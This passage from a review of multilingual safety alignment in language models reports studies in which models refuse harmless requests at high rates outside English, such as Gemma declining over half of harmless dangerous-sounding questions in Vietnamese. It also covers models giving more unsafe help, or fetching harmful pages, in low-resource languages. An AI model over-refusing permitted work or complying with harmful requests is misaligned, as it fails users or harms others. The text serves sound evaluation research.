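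For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the language of that reasoning might matter too. Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 safety examples and tested it in five languages. The share of safe replies was 37% without this training, 66% after training in English, 81% when the prompts were translated and 83% when the reasoning was translated as well. Translating the prompts accounted for most of the gain over training in English, though it may also have multiplied the number of examples.

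### Training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues also used MSafeTemp to train models. They first fine-tuned each model on refusals of the harmful requests, helpful answers to their harmless counterparts, and general instructions. They then applied direct preference optimisation to pairs of the model's own replies.

The table shows results for the short requests, averaged over languages other than English. The last two columns use the published rates to estimate d′, the distance between the scores of harmful and harmless requests. These estimates are rough because they count every harmful request without an unsafe answer as refused.

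| Model | Unsafe answers, before | Unsafe answers, after | Harmless twins declined, before | Harmless twins declined, after | d′, before | d′, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 6.0% | 2.7 | 3.8 |

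Unsafe answers fell in all four models, and three of them also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Olmo did not get better at this and now refuses more of both, so its drop in unsafe answers seems to come only from a lower threshold for refusing.

Olmo's extra refusals were also all in languages other than English. In English, it refused 10.3% of the harmless twins before training and 10.1% afterwards. In other languages, its refusal rate rose from about a quarter of the English rate to about twice the English rate.

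The training also made the models worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, Apertus-8B's from 63.3% to 51.4% and Olmo's from 83.0% to 76.2%. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instructions they mixed in caused part of the drop. If so, better instructions could avoid some of it.

### Languages absent from the training

The training data cover 44 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the models on 60, including 16 that were not in that data. The table gives unsafe response rates for translated prompts.

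| Model | 43 trained languages, before | 43 trained languages, after | 16 untrained languages, before | 16 untrained languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

After training, the two groups differed by at most 1.2 points, which is good evidence that refusal training carries over between languages. Many of the 16 languages have a close relative in the training data, such as Croatian for Bosnian, Spanish for Catalan and Hindi for Urdu. But a close relative is not always necessary. In Apertus, the rate fell from 13.7% to 1.3% in Georgian and from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque.

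The average again hides the weakest cases. The test has four languages from the southern half of the Sahara and below, leaving aside Amharic, and the training data include two of them:

| Language | In the training data? | Apertus-8B: unsafe answers, before | Apertus-8B: unsafe answers, after | Apertus-8B: harmless twins declined, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | yes | 13.9% | 1.4% | 10.5% |
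| Yoruba | yes | 26.7% | 1.2% | 27.3% |
| Hausa | no | 11.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | no | 12.4% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

Training examples in the language itself seem to have mattered a great deal here, although in Yoruba they also led the model to refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests. In Hausa and Zulu, the model refused no harmless requests, which fits the earlier suggestion that a drop in such refusals can be a sign of weak refusal in general.

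Training made Olmo less safe in one of the trained languages, Amharic, where its unsafe response rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. This could happen if the model improved at Amharic faster than at refusing harmful requests in it, but Neuwinger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Who bears the cost

Safety training can make answers to harmless questions worse even when the model does not refuse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four models with copies that had the refusal direction removed. They asked both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answer was more helpful. The safety cost in a language is roughly the share of comparisons that the copy without refusals wins, with ties counting as half.

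| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in five other languages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the cost is consistently higher for people who don't write in English, but this is true of only two of the four models. A cost of 50% means that the safety-trained version and the version with refusals removed are equally helpful, so Gemma's safety-trained version was more helpful on average, even outside English. Removing refusals also damages a model's general ability somewhat, which lowers the measured cost, so differences between languages are more informative than the absolute levels.

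A control test supports the differences for Gemma and Qwen2.5. On 300 ordinary instructions that should not trigger any safety behaviour, Gemma's extra loss outside English was 6.2 points, compared with 19.3 on questions that sound dangerous, and Qwen2.5 had no extra loss. Most of the extra loss is therefore specific to questions that sound dangerous. On the hardest of these, it came mainly from outright refusals. Gemma declined 22% in English, 46% in Arabic and 53% in Vietnamese. On easier questions, the safety-trained models mostly answered, but with fewer practical details.

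Gemma seems to distinguish harmful from harmless requests less well in Vietnamese than in English. In Vietnamese, it refused far more harmless questions but also gave slightly more unsafe answers to the MultiJail prompts (8.3%, against 5.4% in English).

Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, themselves. Both received the same 60,000 instructions in six languages. One then received 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other received 20,000 safety examples in English. The safety cost was higher in English, at 57.9%, than in four other languages, where it averaged 41.6%. In Olmo, whose new safety data were mostly in languages other than English, the cost appeared in those languages. Both results would make sense if the cost arises in whichever languages training makes a model refuse more readily, though two models are little evidence.

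### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with money for a limited number of safety examples must choose between English, a related language and the target language itself. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, treat such choices as an optimisation problem. (The lead author is a different Cai from the one behind the shared-distribution method.) If n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of examples from each group, c is the cost of an example and M is the resulting performance in a group, the developer chooses the numbers that maximise

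a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + … , while c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … stays within the budget.

The weights a represent how much the developer cares about each group. M can depend on examples from every group, because data from one group may help another.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has 1,200 units of money to improve a model in two languages, a target language and a close relative. An example costs 1 unit in English, 2 in the related language and 4 in the target. Each example in one of the two languages counts as 0.4 of an example in the other. An English example counts as 0.2 of an example in the related language and 0.1 of one in the target. Performance in each language is the square root of its effective number of examples, as in an illustration by Cai and colleagues, so each new example helps less than the one before.

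| Money spent on | Examples | Performance, related language | Performance, target language | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,200 | 15.5 | 11.0 | 26.4 |
| Related language | 600 | 24.5 | 15.5 | 40.0 |
| Target language | 300 | 11.0 | 17.3 | 28.3 |
| Half on each of the two | 300 + 150 | 19.0 | 16.4 | 35.4 |

For instance, 600 examples in the related language count as 600 × 0.4 = 240 in the target, and √240 is 15.5.

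If the developer cares only about speakers of the target language, the best examples to buy are those with the most value per unit of money. This is 0.1 for English, 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 for the related language and 1 / 4 = 0.25 for the target language, so target-language examples are best. If they cost more than 5 units each, related-language examples would be better even for target speakers. If the developer cares equally about both languages, related-language examples are by far the best choice at the original prices.

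The answer changes if little carries over between the two languages, perhaps because they use different scripts, as Persian and Tajik do. If an example in one language is only a tenth as useful in the other, the best plan allocates about 160 units to the target language and the rest to its relative.

A developer will not know these values in advance, so Cai and colleagues propose spending the budget in small steps. After each step, the developer uses recent results to estimate how much one more batch from each group would help, then buys the batch with the largest expected gain for its cost. They prove that this finds the best division when each new batch from a group helps no more than the one before it and the gain from one group's data doesn't depend on how much the others have supplied. The second condition fails in the invented case above, but the method still came close to the best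 division in their numerical experiments with such overlaps.

They also tested it on simulated polygenic scores for people of European and African ancestry. The simulated disease was easier to predict in people of African ancestry, the reverse of the usual pattern. Under a rule that always adds data for the group with the worst predictions, all the added data went to the European group, whose score barely improved, and the African group missed a much larger gain. For refusal, always buying data for the language with the highest unsafe response rate could waste money in the same way if the model knows too little of that language to learn from the examples.

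### What is known about the value of an example

The best evidence on how much a training example in one language improves safety in another comes from a further experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues. They trained the smaller Llama model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples for each, and tested it in all 12 languages. The table shows some of the unsafe response rates.

| Training language | Tested in English | Tested in Lithuanian | Tested in Latvian |
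|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| French | 1.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Lithuanian | 26.6% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 18.0% | 8.1% |

English examples protected Latvian speakers better than Latvian examples did. The same was true of seven of the 11 other languages, including Polish and Slovak. Lithuanian is Latvian's closest relative in the set, but Lithuanian examples protected Latvian speakers less than English or French ones did. For this model, English examples would be the best ones to buy for Latvian even if examples cost the same in every language.

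One possible reason is that the model is far better at English and so generalizes more from English examples. After English-only training, it also tended to answer in the wrong language, which may have made some replies safe but unhelpful. The results probably do not apply to the larger model, where adding the other languages to English cut unsafe answers in Latvian from 7.5% to 1.1%. They also come from European languages with a fair amount of text. After training in 44 other languages, Apertus still gave unsafe answers about 7% of the time in Hausa and about 10% in Zulu.

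No study has yet divided a fixed number of safety examples between languages in different ways and measured both unsafe answers and over-refusal, so it is unknown how many Hausa examples would bring Apertus's rate in Hausa down to the 1% it reached in Yoruba, or whether spending the same money on Swahili would achieve more. These experiments also don't compare the effect of more ordinary text in a language with that of more safety examples. For harms that exist in only one country, nobody has even measured the effect of more general examples, such as how much a translated example about fraud in general helps a model refuse a request about jeonse fraud.

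## How to test a language that training barely covered

Researchers need a test that works in Hausa to tell whether new training data has made a model safer in that language. Incoherent replies, bad translations and unreliable judge models distort results, often more in languages with little text, so they can create a false gap with English or hide a real one.

### A perfect score in Hausa

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) sent 500 harmful prompts in Hausa to Qwen2.5-7B before training it further. A Gemini model judged all 500 replies safe, and the paper reports this as a refusal rate of 100%.

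The judge also rated how well the replies were written, and those ratings explain the score. It rated 96.2% of them low, meaning incoherent, in the wrong language or unrelated to the prompt. One prompt asked how to steal candles from a chain of shops, and the model produced a muddled description of the chain. That reply neither refused nor helped, but the judge could choose only "safe" or "unsafe", so it chose "safe". The 100% is therefore the share of replies without harmful content. When Aziz and colleagues had a judge look for refusals in Amharic and Yoruba, the same model's rates were far lower.

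Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model on safe Hausa replies and then applied direct preference optimisation. They used 3,000 human-corrected examples, either alone or with 7,000 raw machine translations. The quality score counts a high rating as 1 and a medium one as 0.5.

| Version of the model | Harmful prompts: replies judged safe | Quality of those replies | Harmless prompts declined | Helpfulness on harmless prompts |
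|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 0.021 | 9.6% | 0.256 |
| Fine-tuned, 3,000 examples | 100% | 0.238 | 40.5% | 0.180 |
| Fine-tuned, 10,000 examples | 100% | 0.350 | 24.5% | 0.260 |
| With preference training, 3,000 | 100% | 0.023 | 11.0% | 0.255 |
| With preference training, 10,000 | 100% | 0.036 | 11.0% | 0.235 |

The first column is the same for every version, so it can't show any effect of training. Preference training seems to have mostly undone the fine-tuning. All the scores return almost to their starting values, and in the published examples the preference-trained versions again write muddled Hausa or switch to Chinese. This explanation is simpler and fits better than Lemofouet and colleagues' conclusion that preference training taught the model to refuse more precisely.

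The figures for harmless prompts also need caution. The judge labelled each reply helpful, partly helpful or refused, and a partly helpful reply earned half a point. If the untrained model declined 9.6% of the prompts, its score should be at least 0.45, but the published score is 0.256. The judge also rated as helpful an answer that described *dahu*, a millet dish, as an organisation that looks after animals.

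### When a missing action is not a refusal

Many assistants can use tools, such as one that fetches web pages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested ten models on 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would help with the harm. The model first decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote an answer. The software records every tool call, so counting the calls requires no judge. The table gives averages over the ten models and the amount of text each language has in mC4, a public collection of web text.

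| Language of the request | Text in mC4 (billion tokens) | Harmful requests that led to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2,733 | 46.9% |
| Chinese | 39 | 53.9% |
| Hindi | 24 | 57.9% |
| Swahili | 1.0 | 65.8% |
| Haitian Creole | 0.2 | 77.1% |
| Lao | 0.1 | 75.2% |
| Igbo | 0.09 | 74.5% |

Calls became more common as the amount of text fell, though not in every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's call rate rose from 39.5% in English to 100% in both Lao and Haitian Creole, while Gemma-4-31B's stayed between 34% and 37% in all three languages.

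A model might call tools more often in Igbo regardless of the request. To check this, the researchers also sent harmless requests for a summary of the same pages. The last column gives d′, the earlier estimate of how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, with every missing call counted as a refusal.

| Models | Language | Harmful requests that led to a call | Harmless requests that led to a call | d′ |
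|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | English | 61.7% | 97.2% | 1.61 |
| Four small open models | Igbo | 92.2% | 93.7% | 0.11 |
| Four closed models | English | 39.1% | 95.5% | 1.97 |
| Four closed models | Igbo | 73.3% | 95.3% | 1.05 |

Tool calls for harmless requests barely changed, so the models were not just using the tool more overall. In Igbo, the small models fetched pages for harmful requests almost as often as for harmless ones.

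Treating every missing call as a refusal is a simplification. For Lao and Haitian Creole, another model sorted the replies that came without a call. One category, "deflection", covers replies in which the tested model said it could not read or recognise the language.

| Models | Language | Refusal | Deflection | Misunderstanding or unusable reply | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open (3–14 billion parameters) | Lao | 65.5% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
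| Small open | Haitian Creole | 54.1% | 6.8% | 36.5% | 2.7% |
| Larger open (27–31 billion) | Lao | 96.5% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Larger open | Haitian Creole | 96.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Closed | Lao | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Closed | Haitian Creole | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the larger open and closed models didn't call the tool, they had almost always refused the request, but this was often not true of the small models. The small models' percentages are based on only about 87 replies in Lao and 74 in Haitian Creole, because these models called the tool for more than 90% of requests. Counting their replies that had neither a tool call nor a refusal as refusals would therefore raise their overall refusal rate by only a few points.

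The mistake matters more for the answers that followed a call. In the small models, unusable answers rose from 8.2% in English to 22.0% in the four languages with the least text, while refusals stayed near 25%. The share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7%, which could be mistaken for an improvement in safety. These shares are estimates, since no person checked the model that sorted the answers.

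Poor comprehension does not explain every low rate of unsafe answers. In the Grok models, which were safer outside English, Zhang and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of replies.

### Faulty prompts

A mistranslated prompt can make a model look more or less safe in a language than it is. In MultiJail, for example, a request about drugging someone's drink became one about stealing a drink. If a translation removes the harm, the model will probably answer. A judge that counts every answer as a failure will then make the language look unsafe, while one that checks for harmful content will make it look safe.

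In the tool-use study, a strict automated check accepted 96.6% of the Haitian Creole translations but only 74.0% of the Igbo ones. When the researchers kept only the Igbo prompts that passed every check, the rise in tool calls over English shrank from 27.5 to 23.3 points, so bad translation explains little of that gap. But for the four closed models in Hindi, using a second translator's version cut the rise from 4.3 points to 1.0, so a difference of a few points between languages may come from the choice of translator.

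Even a perfect translation can change how a prompt comes across. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to review 30 prompts that were translated flawlessly but differed in difficulty from the English versions by an unusual amount. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Five of those 12 seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English.

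A prompt can also be harmful in one country and harmless in another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint test by government institutes in which Canadian reviewers assessed the Cantonese replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether the model would respect the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

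Some prompts are harmless from the start. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. A model that correctly refused only the other 270 in English would have a refusal rate of 85.7%. If it refused every prompt in Thai, Thai would look 14 points safer, although the whole difference would be over-refusal. Testing the model on prompts known to be harmless would reveal the over-refusal.

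### Unreliable judges

The joint test compared a judge model's labels with those of human reviewers in ten languages. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi and at most 5% in Swahili. A judge model is therefore not necessarily reliable in a language with plenty of text.

Most often, the judge accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what the test needs and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

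One remedy is to translate replies into English before judging them. The literature review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites a study in which this detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages. Translation still leaves errors. In the tool-use study, harm labels for original replies and their English translations agreed in 72% to 95% of cases, depending on the language and experiment.

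A sample of human labels also allows a correction. Let s be the share of real refusals that the judge recognises and f the share of other replies that it wrongly calls refusals. Then

true refusal rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful prompts in the target language. If the judge correctly labels 95% of refusals (s = 0.95) and mislabels 20% of other responses as refusals (f = 0.20), the measured refusal rate is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65%. The formula recovers the true rate, (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60. In English, where s might be 0.98 and f 0.02, a true rate of 90% would be measured as 88.4%. The judge's errors would therefore shrink the gap between the two languages from 30 points to about 23.

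The human sample limits how accurate the correction can be. If native speakers check 100 refusals and 100 other replies, the corrected rate in this example is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, before adding the usual sampling error.

### One reply per prompt

If a model answers a prompt unsafely 10% of the time, a tester who samples one reply has a 10% chance of seeing an unsafe answer. Sampling ten replies raises that chance to 65%. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of sampling more replies in a simulation where one underlying trait determined how safe each model was. That trait accounted for 24% of the variation in the results with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten.

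Repeating prompts is no substitute for having many of them. If ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt, then k replies to each of n prompts carry about as much information as

n × k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

single replies to different prompts. With a ρ of 0.6, ten replies to each of 200 prompts count as about 310 separate prompts instead of 2,000. Ten replies to each of 20 prompts count as only 31.

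### A test design

A developer could avoid most of these errors with a test of about 400 harmful requests per language. Translators would adapt half of them from English, and native speakers would write the other half from scratch. Translators would also put the locally written requests into English when they make sense in an English-speaking setting, a step that the two-by-two test in Korean left out. Each harmful request would be paired with a harmless one in nearly the same wording. Five replies to each prompt would give 4,000 replies per model and language.

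Before the test, speakers of the language who did not write or translate the prompts would read all of them. They would check whether the harmful requests are still harmful after translation, whether the wording is natural, and whether the request is illegal or dangerous in the relevant country. They would also label harmful and harmless versions without being told which were meant to be harmful, and their disagreements would show where people differ about what counts as harm.

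The labels for replies should at least separate refusals, deflections, unusable replies, harmful answers and harmless answers, with an extra mark for refusals that also give harmful details. The joint test had to add a "not applicable" label partway through because some replies fitted neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable". A judge model could label all 4,000 replies, while native speakers label a random sample from each category so that the developer can correct the judge's errors.

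The tool-use study offers another easy check, which is to ask the model to summarise each request in English. If it can't, an apparent refusal is weak evidence about its safety training. The developer can then report separate refusal rates for requests the model understood and those it didn't. Publishing only one measure would be risky because different measures can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did for genetic scores.

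The test languages should vary in the features that might predict the gap, and some pairs should differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters differ only in script. Swahili and Yoruba both use Latin letters, but Swahili has about eleven times as much text in the collections that *AfriqueLLM* counted. The test needs at least two languages for each script, or the analysis will confuse the effects of script and language, as happened in the study of sycophancy. A developer who wants to forecast results for untested languages should also test several languages that have very little text. With repeated replies from several models, the item response model can separate difficult languages from difficult prompts.

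Later training can change a test result, so one round of testing is not enough. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, fine-tuned small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on English safety data alone or on English and Italian data. Training in English sometimes failed to make the models safer in Italian and made some less safe in it, although Italian is a well-covered language.

### How many prompts each language needs

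The number of prompts depends on the size of the gap that the developer wants to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If the prompts in the two languages are independent, the number needed in each language is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196. For a fall from 90% to 85%, it is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 = 682. Halving the gap more than triples the number of prompts.

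| Difference to detect | Prompts per language, about |
|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful prompts fall from 90% to 70% | 60 |
| Refusals of harmful prompts fall from 90% to 80% | 200 |
| Refusals of harmful prompts fall from 90% to 85% | 680 |
| Refusals of harmful prompts fall from 99% to 95% | 280 |
| Refusals of harmful prompts fall from 99% to 97% | 760 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts rise from 5% to 10% | 430 |

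Faruna's test in West African languages used 14 prompts per language. By the same formula, a fall from 90% would have to be about 44 points for a test of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Testing the same requests in both languages can reduce the number needed, because requests that get the same result in both no longer add noise. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 90% in English to 80% in the target language, with 12% of requests refused only in English and 2% refused only in the target language. About 110 matched requests are then enough to detect the drop. Matching doesn't reduce the number if failures in the two languages are unrelated.

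Testing many languages requires more prompts in each. If a developer tests 20 languages with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, they can expect one false alarm even if no language has a gap. Keeping the risk of any false alarm near 5% requires a threshold of 0.25% per language, which raises the number of prompts needed in each from 200 to about 370. Detecting the same fall within one topic, such as cybercrime, requires the full number of prompts on that topic alone.

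### What governments and Anthropic publish

The joint test is the most detailed official exercise on this subject. Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presented the test in February 2025.

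Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, and stayed within about 10 to 15 points. Results were worst for prompts that tried to override the model's instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages, by up to 8 points for one and 14 for the other.

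The institutes published their prompts, how often the judge disagreed with people in each language, and examples of replies that went wrong. They didn't say which results belong to which model, so a company that uses Gemma 2 in Swahili can't look up the model's score, although the two models differed by up to 31 points in that language. The headline rates also combine harmful and innocent requests, so readers can't separate unsafe answers from over-refusal. Most languages had few reviewers, and the results come from one reply per prompt. The institutes had only 148 prompts for Cantonese, too few to reliably detect a fall from 90% to 80%.

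The same network ran a further test on agents in July 2025, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), another page from the Australian department. The test covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

Anthropic reports testing both harmful and harmless requests in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, across 16 policy areas and the same seven languages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced a successor in November, so these tests were of the previous version.

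| Fable 5.1, all seven languages together | Without a product's instructions | In the Claude.ai app |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: replies that did not assist | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests declined | 0% | 0.34% |

If each language supplied an equal share of the prompts, only one of these four pooled figures, the 94.67% discussed at the start, is compatible with a large gap between languages. Even if every failure in the app were in one language, that language would still have a harmless response rate of about 97% and decline only 2.4% of harmless requests. Without the product's instructions, the model declined no harmless request in any language.

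The card's section on these results pools the languages and leaves out low-resource ones. It also doesn't give the number of prompts or indicate whether native speakers wrote or checked them. Anthropic could report each language separately without losing much precision. The published margin of error for the 94.67% is 0.73 points. If each language had an equal share of the prompts, the margin for a single language would be about 1.9 points, small enough to reveal a ten-point gap between Hindi and English.
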